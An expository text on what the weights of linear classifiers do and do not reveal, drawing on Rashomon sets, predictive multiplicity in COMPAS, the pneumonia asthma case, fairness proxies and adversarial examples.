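With far more features than examples, some linear classifier almost certainly gets every training example right, as *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) points out. As with the two-word filter's three messages, logistic regression without a penalty then has no finite solution. Soudry and colleagues proved what gradient descent does in that case. After t steps, the weights are

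w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the support vector machine's solution. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets. The weights therefore grow without limit, while their direction approaches that of ŵ, the maximum-margin direction. This happens because an example's influence on the next step shrinks exponentially as its label × score grows. Late in training, only the support vectors, which lie closest to the boundary, still count.

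For the three messages, ŵ is (2, −1). With a learning rate of 1, the formula gives weights of about (12.0, −5.8) after 1,000 steps and (25.8, −12.7) after a million. The ratio of the weights barely changes, from −2.07 to −2.03, but one more "meeting" divides the odds of spam by about 330 after 1,000 steps and by about 330,000 after a million. Both filters learned from the same three messages, so their confidence differs only because one trained for longer.

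*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats the direction as the meaningful result. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that the maximum-margin direction is desirable because classifiers with a large margin have better guarantees of accuracy on new cases. However, the direction also depends on the training method. If the only training message is spam that contains "prize" twice and "winner" once, gradient descent from zero gives "prize" twice the weight of "winner". A method that always adjusts whichever single weight lowers the loss fastest gives weight only to "prize". Soudry and colleagues add that Adam, a popular training method that adapts its step sizes, also changes the result.

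### Many good models and many accounts

On real data, models seldom have exactly the same accuracy, but many come close. This is usually called the Rashomon effect, a name Breiman (2001) introduced in *Statistical Modeling*, after a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. Suppose a statistician has 30 variables and wants the best linear regression that uses five. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and usually many of them have errors within 1 per cent of the lowest. Breiman gives three such equations as an illustration. The only variable that appears in more than one is number 8, which has a weight of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another.

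Breiman also reanalysed data on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. A logistic regression on all 19 variables had an error rate of 17.4 per cent. Variables 7 and 11 were the most important, judged by weight divided by standard error, but a regression on those two alone had an error rate of 22.9 per cent, worse than the 20.6 per cent from predicting that every patient would survive. Variable 12 alone gave an error rate of 15.7 per cent, lower than all 19 together.

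Variables 12 and 17 were highly correlated, so either could replace the other. Breiman used this to explain an earlier result by the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron, who had repeated a variable selection on 500 resampled versions of the data. None of the four variables in the original analysis appeared in more than 60 per cent of the repetitions. When 12 was selected, 17 tended not to be, so each looked dispensable. Collinearity is not the full explanation, because removing either variable barely changed the ranking by weights. With 19 variables and only 32 deaths, the weights were probably also poor estimates.

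A Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind whose error is close to the best. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) proposed examining the whole set. They measured a model's reliance on a feature with a form of permutation importance, dividing the loss after scrambling the feature by the original loss. A value of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest value in the Rashomon set.

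Fisher and colleagues used it to study COMPAS, the proprietary tool that ProPublica had tried to explain with a single linear model. They considered a broad class of models that predict COMPAS scores well, and concluded that race and sex were probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion assumes that at least one good model in the class relies on these features as much as COMPAS does, which is a weaker assumption than ProPublica's that one particular model does.

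In *Variable Importance Clouds*, Dong and Rudin (2020) applied the idea to logistic regressions that predict reoffending within two years, using records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They sampled weights around the best model and kept those with nearly as low a loss. Some of these models did not rely on race at all, while in others scrambling race raised the loss by about 5 per cent. Scrambling prior criminal record raised it by up to about 13 per cent. The models that relied least on prior record had to rely somewhat more on race to stay as accurate.

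Classifiers with nearly the same loss can differ considerably in some weights and very little in others. Dong and Rudin's second data set records whether drivers would accept a coupon for a coffee shop. Dong and Rudin distrusted the answers about having no urgent place to go, so they looked for a good model that relied on those answers as little as possible. The weight on that feature fell from 1.05 to 0.70, while the weight on being male rose from 0.18 to 0.49 and the weight on driving with friends rose from 0.17 to 0.46. The logistic loss was only 3 per cent higher. The weight on never drinking coffee hardly changed (−2.03 and −2.18), and scrambling that feature raised the loss by at least 19 per cent in every good model.

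### Equal accuracy, different people

Classifiers with similar accuracy may also classify the same person differently. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, 2019) measured this for linear classifiers on eight US data sets about reoffending and failure to appear in court. They found the classifier with the fewest training errors, then searched all linear classifiers with an error rate at most one percentage point higher.

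In the COMPAS data on rearrest, with 5,380 people and 18 yes-or-no features, the best classifier was wrong 32.7 per cent of the time. A single rival classifier within the margin differed from it on 17 per cent of predictions. For 44 per cent of the people, at least one rival within the margin gave the opposite prediction. Across the eight data sets, that share ranged from 4 to 53 per cent.

The paper lists the weights of the best classifier and two alternatives, one that reverses the prediction for a particular person and one that reverses as many predictions as possible. The search method fixes the sum of the absolute weights, so the weights can be compared across classifiers.

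| | Best classifier | Rival for one person | Rival with most reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 32.7% | 32.7% | 33.6% |
| Aged 25 or under | 0.5 | 10.3 | 7.7 |
| Aged 46 or over | −16.4 | −9.9 | −7.8 |
| Female | −16.3 | −9.7 | −7.6 |
| Two or more prior offences | 16.4 | 19.8 | 7.4 |
| Misdemeanour charge | −0.2 | −0.2 | −7.5 |

The rival classifier for one person has the same training error as the best classifier, to the precision printed, yet it gives about 20 times as much weight to being 25 or under. The rival with the most reversals does slightly worse, with a test error of 34.5 per cent against 33.4. But the test set had only about 1,080 people, and the two classifiers labelled 15 per cent of them differently. The difference of 1.1 points is therefore about one standard error, which is weak evidence that the best classifier is more accurate.

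When there are only two classes, two classifiers can disagree no more often than their error rates combined, because one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree. Two mail filters that are each wrong 2 per cent of the time can differ on at most 4 per cent of messages, but their weights can still be as far apart as (4, 0) and (10, −6).

More data will not always break a tie between equally accurate classifiers. Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 people and two yes-or-no features, in which each of the four combinations describes 25 people. The outcome is positive for those who have exactly one of the two features. A linear classifier can get at most 75 people right. Four different ones reach that maximum, and any two of them disagree about 50 people. Adding more cases in the same proportions would leave the four tied.

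This arbitrariness can affect some groups more than others. In the COMPAS data on violent crime, the choice of classifier affected the predictions for 72.9 per cent of African Americans and 37.2 per cent of white people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), which studied classifiers that output probabilities, found a different pattern for rearrest, with predictions affected for 98 per cent of Hispanic people, 49 per cent of white people and 39 per cent of African Americans.

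### Listing the best thousand

Breiman could only say that there were probably many good subsets, but researchers can now list the best ones, even for much larger problems. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (Liu and Lodi, 2026) describes a program that searches for logistic regressions with a limited number of features and rules out groups of candidates once it can prove that none is good enough. Liu and Lodi tested it on simulated data with 1,000 cases and 1,000 features, where neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.9 and only every hundredth feature affected the outcome. Each model could use ten features, which allows about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations.

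The program collected the 1,000 best combinations whose loss was within 10 per cent of the lowest. The features that appeared most often, and whose removal raised the loss most, closely matched the ten real ones. The main exception was feature 599, which appeared in place of feature 600. It had no effect of its own, but it was so similar to feature 600 that the two received similar importance scores. Someone who saw only one model with feature 599 would not have known that it was a substitute for feature 600.

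A linear classifier can use the same features each time it is retrained even when different weights would be just as accurate. Guidotti and Ruggieri (2018), in *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models*, trained linear models, decision trees and sets of rules on 50 overlapping portions of each of ten data sets. The linear models were the most consistent in which features they used, though also the least accurate. That consistency is useful to a lender who retrains a scorecard every year and wants its criteria to stay the same. But any two portions shared about nine tenths of their examples, and a linear model with a squared penalty gives almost every feature some weight, so it uses nearly the same features every time. A training method can also repeatedly choose the same weights from many sets that are almost equally accurate. For example, the squared penalty would give "wire" and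 "transfer" weights of (2, 2) on every run, although (4, 0) would be just as accurate.

### Only one classifier makes the decision

A lender could reply that what another scorecard might have done is irrelevant to why Carol was refused. Her application went through only one scorecard, which had a weight of −0.8 on missed payments.

This is correct as a claim about what the classifier's output depends on. The weights describe the classifier in use exactly, even if other classifiers with different weights are equally accurate.

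The reply does not explain why the lender's classifier has those weights. Suppose again that Carol's file contains one reminder letter for each missed payment. A scorecard with −0.4 on each feature would give every applicant with such a file the same score as one with −0.8 on missed payments and zero on letters. Under the American rule that reasons must relate to factors "actually scored", the lender could list the letters as a reason for refusal with the first scorecard but not the second, and either notice would be true. The borrowers' records support a total of −0.8 but give no reason to divide it either way between the two features. The lender may have a reason of its own, such as wanting a shorter form.

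The gap is more serious for people whose prediction depends on which classifier is chosen. A defendant in the 44 per cent can get an accurate account of how the deployed classifier reached its prediction, and still object that an almost equally accurate one would have predicted the opposite. Marx and colleagues suggest that organisations could give such people the favourable prediction, or not use a classifier at all. Adding another criterion may not settle the choice, because when they looked for the competing classifiers with the smallest difference in accuracy between African Americans and others, 102 were within 1 per cent of the best on that criterion too.

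The reply also doesn't help anyone who uses the weights to learn about the world, which was Breiman's main concern. If a hospital deploys one of three equally accurate equations, its choice is not evidence that the variables in that equation are the ones that matter to the disease.

### Reporting a range

One remedy is to publish each weight with the lowest and highest values it takes in the Rashomon set. If the whole range is negative, every good classifier of that kind lowers the score when the feature rises. If the range includes zero, another good classifier may ignore the feature or give it a weight of the opposite sign.

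Looking at each weight's range separately can mislead when features are correlated. Without a penalty, the weight on "wire" could be any number, and so could the weight on "transfer", which makes the phrase look irrelevant. Yet the two weights always sum to 4. Dong and Rudin avoid this problem by plotting models' reliance on one feature against their reliance on another, to show when one feature makes up for the other. A model's reliance on a feature is not interchangeable with its weight. In one of their examples, several models have the same weight of 0.5 on a feature but rely on it to different degrees, because their weights on a correlated feature differ.

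The width of a range also depends on which classifiers count as nearly as good. Marx and colleagues allowed one extra percentage point of error, while Liu and Lodi allowed 10 per cent more loss. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* found that disagreement varied considerably with the performance measure used to define the set. Marx and colleagues sensibly recommend a margin wide enough to include the classifier that performs best on new cases.

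The whole set is also hard to find. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) criticizes exact searches like those of Marx and colleagues as slow and limited to linear classifiers. A faster search can miss most of the disagreement. When Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties on the COMPAS rearrest data, they found conflicting predictions for only 10 per cent of people instead of 44. Liu and Lodi's program is much faster than earlier ones, but if more than 1,000 combinations of features qualify, it is guaranteed to find only the best 1,000. It also stores just one set of weights for each combination, so its output understates how far the weights can vary.

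The range can change with the sample. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, drew 500 resamples from a simulated data set of 124 cases and computed the Rashomon set for each. The sets ranged from ten models to over ten thousand. The importance of one feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample, so some good models did not need it, but from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, where every good model needed it. Donnelly and colleagues therefore combine the results from many resamples into a distribution, which shows how often each level of importance occurs as well as which levels are possible.

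## Can the weights show what in the world the classifier responds to?

Even if every good classifier gave a feature the same weight, that weight would apply only to a column of numbers, and whoever compiled the data chose the column's name. If the office renamed its "meeting" column "lunch", the mail filter's scores would not change. But people use the names to interpret the weights, so they take a weight on "heart rate" to be about how fast a heart beats, which is right only if the column records that.

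A column of data does not always measure what its name suggests. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 American hospitals. In these records, a zero means that a measurement was either normal or missing. About 91 per cent of the patients have a recorded heart rate of zero. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, later modelled the same data and found that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. If a linear classifier had a single positive weight on this column, a dangerously slow pulse of 30 would add almost as little to the risk score as a healthy pulse, because a healthy pulse is recorded as zero and 30 is close to zero.

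Some columns partly reflect doctors' judgments of their patients. In the model that Caruana and colleagues trained, patients with a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory measure that can reveal kidney damage, have a lower predicted risk. The researchers suggest that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. A column's name can also be unclear about when the value was measured. The database holds each patient's most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, so "blood pressure" may be a reading taken after a doctor decided whether to admit the patient.

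### Asthma in the pneumonia models

Cooper and colleagues wanted to identify patients who could safely stay at home. They compared eight methods of predicting which patients would die in hospital, including logistic regression, a neural network and a program that learns if-then rules. They trained the models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. About 11 per cent of the patients died in hospital.

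Rich Caruana, who worked on that project, described one of its findings with colleagues in 2015. The rule learner had produced a rule that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. The logistic regression had learned the same pattern, as a negative weight on asthma. A hospital that followed either model would have been more likely to send people with asthma home, although their risk without hospital treatment is much higher than other patients'.

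The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually put pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight into intensive care, and this worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Some invented figures show what this does to a weight. Suppose that 5 per cent of patients with asthma die under intensive care and 10 per cent of the others die under ordinary care. A logistic regression whose only feature is asthma then has a weight of

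ln(5/95) − ln(10/90) = −0.75

Suppose also that if everyone stayed at home, 30 per cent of those with asthma and 15 per cent of the others would die. The weight would then be

ln(30/70) − ln(15/85) = +0.89

The first weight is correct for predicting deaths among treated patients, but a doctor deciding whom to send home needs the second. That weight cannot be estimated from the hospital records, because they include only patients who were in hospital.

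Cooper and colleagues knew about this gap and state the assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues make the same point about the rule learner in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995). One version of their model labelled 35 per cent of the test patients low-risk, and 99 per cent of those survived, which was the standard the project's doctors had asked for. But the test patients had all received hospital care too. If the model wrongly labelled someone with asthma low-risk, that person would probably survive in intensive care and count as a success.

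So reading the models exposed a problem that the test scores could not. This is good evidence for using models that people can read. The neural network had presumably learned the same pattern, and the team rejected it for use on patients even though it was slightly more accurate than logistic regression on these data. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they did not know what else it had learned. Perhaps pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, and the network had learned to associate pregnancy with lower risk.

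Someone could also have found such a rule without reading weights, by switching the asthma entry for each patient and watching how the network's output changed, then doing the same for the other 45 variables. A table of death rates with and without asthma might have revealed the pattern without any model. A list of weights is quicker to check, though, and in a linear model it is complete.

Not all the readable models in this case were linear. The logistic regression was linear in its features, which were 20 variables and nine products of two variables, such as age times gender. The rule learner was not a linear classifier of the patient's measurements, although it settled conflicts between rules by adding up their strengths, much as SpamAssassin does. The 2015 model was additive, with a curve for each variable and a two-way chart for each of ten pairs of variables. Asthma is a yes-or-no variable,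 so its curve has only two points and amounts to a weight, which was also negative.

The additive model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease and to those with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. Nobody had noticed these two effects in the 1990s, even though the project had readable models then. The rule learner's models contained 204 rules on average, which is a lot to check. The asthma rule was probably also easier to notice because it was so obviously wrong. Readers inspecting a model look for effects that seem wrong, so they are less likely to question one that looks reasonable. For instance, the model assigns a higher risk to patients with cancer, and few doctors would ask whether the size of that effect also depends on how hospitals treat them.

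Even when a reader notices something odd, the model may not show why it is there. In the additive model, the risk jumps slightly at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect changes in people's insurance and habits when they retire. The second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, but it could also be an accident of the sample. They warn against reading the curves as causal effects.

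Repairing the model also required outside knowledge. Caruana and colleagues say that a person can change the weight on asthma to zero or to a positive number. A doctor would have to choose the positive number, as the office manager did for the hand-written mail filter, because the data don't determine it. If the weight were set to zero, asthma would still affect the score through another variable, which counts how many of ten diseases, including asthma, a patient has. If the team deleted the asthma column and retrained, part of its negative weight might shift to related features such as wheezing.

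### "Chicago" in the hotel reviews

In the second case, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, trained a linear support vector machine to detect fake hotel reviews from their words. They used 1,600 reviews, keeping a fifth for testing, and the classifier labelled 86.3 per cent of the test reviews correctly. The word "Chicago" counted towards "deceptive". In one fake review, "my", "I", "will" and "back" also counted towards "deceptive", while "on", "that" and "very" counted towards "genuine".

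The weights do not show why the name of a city should be a sign of lying. The reason lies in how researchers collected the reviews, which all covered 20 Chicago hotels. Half came from TripAdvisor, and paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk wrote the other half about stays they had only imagined. According to Lai and colleagues, people who imagine a stay tend to name the city because they cannot mention specific places. In a review of a New York hotel, "Chicago" might instead be part of a specific comparison, and so a sign that the writer had really travelled.

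This explanation is plausible, and it fits a guideline that genuine reviews describe space more concretely, with words like "bathroom" and "location". But the guideline also came from linear classifiers of such reviews, so it is not independent support. The two halves of the data also differ in more than honesty, since the fake reviews were a paid task and the genuine ones were unprompted. Any difference in vocabulary between the two groups of writers helps the classifier, even if it is unrelated to lying. Lai and colleagues accept that the task may differ from deception with malicious intent. For example, a hotel owner who writes a fake review knows the building well and might mention the bathroom.

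The researchers tested whether people could learn the classifier's patterns. In their first experiment, 480 people each judged 20 reviews. Some had no training, while others first read guidelines or studied ten examples with the ten most heavily weighted words highlighted. People with training were right around 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Accuracy was higher with each of the five kinds of training than with none, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. Only two of the 480 people did better than the classifier on the reviews they saw.

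In a second experiment, all participants took a tutorial, and some also saw highlighted words while they judged the reviews. Highlights that showed which words were important, but not which class each word favoured, made no significant difference to accuracy. When colours also showed the sign of each weight, accuracy rose to about 70 per cent. Of the 320 people who saw signed highlights, with or without further help, 26 beat the classifier.

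Interviews with 16 students help explain why the tutorials did so little. All 12 who had studied examples were confused about why particular words counted as deceptive or genuine. Seven of them relied on memorising or matching words, and one recited that "I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". These students knew the signs of the weights and could use them, but they could not have said what to expect from a review of a hotel in another city. Lai and colleagues conclude that tutorials should also explain why a feature is useful, which is hard to automate.

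### Hair length in a hiring model

In the third case, the designers' instructions to the training program explain the weight. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) simulated 2,000 job applicants. The men had 11 years of experience on average and the women had 5, and the women had longer hair. Past employers had hired on experience alone, so they had hired far more men. A classifier trained on their decisions in the usual way also relied on experience and ignored hair length.

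The researchers then applied a method meant to equalise men's and women's hiring rates without treating anyone differently because of their sex. The training program uses each applicant's sex to bring the two rates together, but the finished classifier does not have sex as an input. The resulting classifier gave positive weight to long hair, which brought women's hiring rate to 105 per cent of men's.

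A formula with invented weights shows how this works. Suppose women's hair is 17.5 centimetres long on average and men's is 7.8, and the employer hires anyone who scores zero or more on

score = years of experience + 0.6 × hair length − 15

The average woman scores 0.5 and the average man about 0.7, so the 6-year gap in experience almost disappears from the scores. But a woman with 12 years of experience and 3 centimetres of hair scores −1.2, and a man with 7 years and 15 centimetres scores 1. An employer who required ten years of experience and ignored hair would hire the woman and not the man. Lipton and colleagues found such people in their simulation, where the classifier rejected several women with 12 or more years of experience because their hair was short.

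Hair length has a weight in this formula because it helps to identify women, whose scores the training program had to raise. It is a proxy, a feature that carries information about another property, in this case one that the classifier was not allowed to use. Someone who had only the formula might wrongly suppose that long-haired employees do better work, or that the employer likes long hair.

Few employers would record hair length, but more ordinary features can also act as proxies for gender. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) discusses graduate admissions in computer science, where such a method can favour applicants in human-computer interaction, which more women have historically chosen, over those in machine learning. Someone reading the weights could easily mistake this pattern for the department's academic preference.

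### Zero and non-zero weights on a protected trait

A zero weight on sex shows that changing the recorded sex, and nothing else, would leave the score unchanged. It does not show that men and women get similar scores, or that the classifier has no information about sex. For a linear classifier, the average gap in score between two groups is

w₁(m₁ − f₁) + w₂(m₂ − f₂) + … + wₙ(mₙ − fₙ)

where m and f are the features' average values for men and women. If a classifier's only weight is 1 per year of experience, the gap in the simulated data is 11 − 5 = 6 points, although sex has no weight at all. Many small weights can also add up. Ten features that each have a weight of 0.2 and differ by half a unit between the groups create a gap of 1 point, and none of the ten would stand out in the list.

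The formula requires the groups' averages, which the weights do not contain. It also does not show whether a gap is fair. Experience may matter for the job in a way that hair length does not, but women may have less experience because earlier employers refused to hire them.

In the extreme case, other features reveal the trait completely. Suppose an employer deletes the column for sex, which had a weight of −2 for women, but keeps a column that records whether applicants call themselves "Ms" or "Mr". If everyone's title matches their sex, a weight of −2 on "Ms" gives every applicant the same score as before. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a classifier should be no less legally suspect than one that uses sex directly. They say that perfect proxies are unlikely but that partial ones are common wherever discrimination is a concern.

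They also ran a test on data from about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme, where the admission rates for men and women were within one percentage point of each other. To introduce bias, they changed a quarter of the admitted women's labels to "rejected", then trained a logistic regression without sex as a feature. The other features, such as country and field of interest, predicted sex only slightly better than chance, but the classifier still admitted women at 71.4 per cent of the men's rate. Some of this gap may reflect real differences between the applications, but leaving sex out of the inputs did not guarantee equal treatment.

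A non-zero weight on sex does not by itself show discrimination either. The weight may cancel variation linked to sex in another feature, as an earlier section described, or the designer may have added it to help the disadvantaged group. For example, instead of using hair length, the employer in the simulation could require ten years of experience from men and four from women. This is the same as giving every woman six extra points and requiring a score of ten from everyone. Hiring rates would be roughly equal, and within each sex the most experienced people would still come first.

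Lipton and colleagues prove that separate thresholds of this kind give the highest accuracy for a required degree of equality between the groups. In the master's programme data, the method that hid sex from the finished classifier could raise women's admission rate to at most 77.6 per cent of men's. It also rejected 43 applicants whom the ordinary classifier would have admitted, including five women whose files resembled men's. Separate thresholds could make the rates nearly equal while reducing accuracy by less than one percentage point.

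Under US law, a classifier's weights do not settle whether there has been disparate treatment. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) explains that machine learning researchers often define disparate treatment as using a protected trait in a decision, but the key legal question is whether the people responsible intended to discriminate. It expresses doubt that the concept applies to the non-human parts of a system. But good intentions are not always a defence. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a city abandoned planned promotions to avoid unequal results between racial groups. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment because the city lacked strong evidence that going ahead would have made it liable. An employer who adds six points for women might therefore face a similar challenge, while one who uses proxies to exclude women could cite the classifier's zero weight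 on gender in its defence.

### Which label the weights predict

In the pneumonia data, "alive" means that the patient left the hospital, moved to another one, or was still there after 60 days. Someone who transferred and died a week later counts as alive. The weights describe what predicts this recorded label, so a reader who assumes that "alive" means the patient survived may misread every one of them.

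The error can be serious when the label stands in for something harder to measure. Suppose a health insurer wants to offer extra care to the patients who need it most. Need is hard to record, so the insurer trains a linear model to predict next year's costs in dollars. Each chronic condition adds $1,000 to a patient's costs, but people who live far from a clinic go less often, which saves $20 per kilometre. The model learns

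predicted cost = 1,000 × conditions − 20 × distance

and the insurer offers extra care to anyone with a prediction of $5,000 or more. A patient with five conditions who lives next to the clinic qualifies. A patient with six conditions who lives 80 kilometres away has a predicted cost of $4,400 and does not. The weight on distance is right about costs, but as a statement about need it would mean that sick people need less care if they live in the countryside. Testing the model against more cost records would only confirm the weight.

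The weights may look ordinary even when the label is biased. A logistic regression trained on the altered admissions data has weights on test scores and fields of interest, but a reader can't tell from them that a quarter of the admitted women were relabeled as rejected. Lipton and colleagues still see an advantage in training on the recorded label without extra constraints. They argue that even if the label reflects prejudice, we at least know what the classifier estimates and can correct for the prejudice when making decisions. That is true only if someone knows how the label arose. An admissions office could hardly choose the right correction from the weights alone.

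### Changing an input and changing what it measures

Advice to refused borrowers, such as the counterfactual statements discussed earlier, usually concerns inputs. Lipton shows how such advice can go wrong with credit scores. FICO, the company behind a widely used American score, trains its models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. One feature is the debt ratio, the share of available credit a person has used. Someone who owes $3,000 on a $5,000 limit has a ratio of 60 per cent, which falls to 30 per cent if the bank raises the limit to $10,000.

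With an invented weight of −0.03 per percentage point, the higher limit adds 0.9 to the score. The new ratio is accurate, but the person has the same income and debt as before, so their ability to repay has not changed. If they had paid off $1,500 instead, the ratio would also have fallen to 30 per cent and the score would have risen by the same amount, but they would probably have become a safer borrower. Lipton adds that FICO itself publishes advice on raising one's score, and that the score may become less accurate when many people follow such advice.

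Haufe and colleagues point out that recommendations like "increase your salary" are usually based on the assumption that the change will lower the actual risk of default as well as the model's estimate of it. The lender should care whether the actual risk falls, even though a borrower who only wants the loan may not.

The asthma weight shows the same problem. If a hospital gives patients with asthma less care because the model predicts low risk for them, their real risk rises while their records stay the same. Lipton notes that using the model to decide who gets treatment would make the model wrong.

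To learn what happens when treatment changes, researchers need data in which treatment varies. Cooper and colleagues say the ideal study would randomly assign pneumonia patients to hospital or home, but they reject it as unethical because some severely ill patients would be sent home. They suggest instead giving a prediction tool to randomly selected doctors, then checking whether those doctors send more patients home and whether their patients do at least as well. They also planned to use records that included patients treated at home, so that a model could make a separate prediction for each place of treatment.

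## Do people who are shown the weights understand the classifier?

A complete and correct list of weights is useful only to someone who can work with it. Lipton's test of simulatability, whether a person can carry out the whole calculation in a reasonable time, depends on the person as well as the model. People can make mistakes with even a tiny model. *Lecture 2* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), from a Stanford course on computer vision, works through an example with four pixels and three classes. The pixel values are 56, 231, 24 and 2, and the class "ship" has weights of 0, 0.25, 0.2 and −0.3 and a bias of −1.2. The slides give a score of 61.95, which omits the bias. The correct score is 60.75. The same mistake appeared four years earlier in *Lecture 3* (Johnson, 2022), from a University of Michigan course. It doesn't change the predicted class, because the image scores 437.9 for "dog",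 but most image classifiers have far more weights to work through.

### Hundreds of small weights

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier has one weight for each of the 784 pixels in a 28 × 28 image, and each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1.

Suppose that every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. Changing one pixel by 0.25 moves the score by 0.025, which changes the odds by about 2.5 per cent. Nobody would call such a pixel a criterion. But if someone raises every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.25 and lowers every other pixel by the same amount, the changes all add up:

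784 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 19.6

This multiplies the odds by more than 300 million. If the direction of each change is random, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically moves by only about 0.7.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on the real classifier, changing every pixel's value by 0.25 in whichever direction counted against the correct digit. The classifier got 1.6 per cent of the ordinary images wrong and 99 per cent of the altered ones. They report that people can still read digits changed this much.

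Someone who reads only the largest weights can miss most of what moves the score, even if those weights are much larger than the rest. Suppose ten weights have a size of 1 and the other 774 have a size of 0.1. Changing each of the ten pixels with large weights by 0.25 shifts the score by at most 2.5, while changing all the others by the same amount can shift it by up to 19.35. We can't tell from the error rates that Goodfellow and colleagues report how evenly the weight was spread in their classifier, so we don't know what share a top-ten list would miss. If a classifier had only ten features, the list would include every weight.

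### A picture of the weights

A linear image classifier has one weight for each pixel, so anyone can display the weights as an image, which is easier for most people to take in than a list of 784 numbers. Goodfellow and colleagues displayed the signs of the weights this way for a classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s. They judged that a human observer would not readily connect the image with those digits.

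Tanay and Griffin (2016) disagree in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They point out that the weights resemble the average 3 minus the average 7, which is a sensible way to tell the two digits apart, and that the changes needed to fool the classifier are easy to see. The disagreement is partly due to the use of different pictures, since a picture of the signs shows a weight of 0.001 in the same shade as a weight of 1. Both papers also rely on their authors' impressions of what people would recognise.

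Tanay and Griffin then enlarged the digits to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a support vector machine with 40,000 weights, about 50 times as many as before. The picture of the weights looked much the same, and the error rate was still 2.7 per cent. A picture of the weights can therefore stay readable when a list of them would be too long to read. In an artificial example, they used images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black in one class and white in the other. The trained weights were close to zero on the left and close to 1 on the right. Anyone who saw a picture of these weights could correctly describe the classifier in a sentence.

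Whether the picture is this clear depends partly on regularisation. With a strong penalty, the weights approach the difference between the average images of the two classes. With a weak one, training can add weight along directions in which the images hardly vary, which changes the picture but few of the decisions. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, the data vary a million times less in one direction than in another, and turning the weights from 9 to 81 degrees towards the low-variance direction changes only 0.2 per cent of the classifications. A person could therefore find one classifier's weights meaningful and another's meaningless even though the two make nearly the same decisions.

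Pictures of weights are also common in teaching. A standard exercise uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so each class has 3,072 weights, which students can display as an image of the same size. *CS231n_Notes_1.2* (2017), a copy of notes from the Stanford course, calls this image a template. The classifier compares a photograph with each of the ten templates by multiplying and adding, then picks the class whose template fits best.

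According to the notes, the template for "horse" seems to have two heads because some horses in the collection face left and others face right. The template for "car" is red, which suggests that red is the most common car colour in the collection. Johnson's general explanation is that a linear classifier has only one template per class, which cannot capture several kinds of example.

The two-headed horse template correctly shows what the score depends on. Suppose one pixel is bright when a horse's head is on the left, another is bright when it is on the right, and both have a weight of 1. A normal horse scores 1 whichever way it faces, and a horse with two heads would score 2. So the template shows what would get a high score, although no horse in the collection looks like it. A viewer who took it for the classifier's representation of a typical horse would be wrong.

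The red in the car template is also meaningful only in comparison with the other nine templates. Adding the same numbers to every class's weights changes no decision, as with the exclamation mark in the three-way review classifier. If someone added a faint green tree to all ten templates, every photograph would still get the same class.

### Few features and small whole numbers

A different remedy is to train a classifier that people can use without a picture. In *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, Ustun and Rudin (2014) recommend using few features, as Rudin's later paper does. They also recommend whole-number weights, which make it easier to compare the influence of different features. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) gives the more practical reason that small whole numbers are easier to add by hand.

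Doctors have long used scorecards of this kind. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) describes CHADS₂, which estimates stroke risk. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or over, and two for an earlier stroke or similar attack. The estimated risk is 1.9 per cent for a total of 0 and 18.2 per cent for a total of 6. A panel of experts chose both the conditions and the points.

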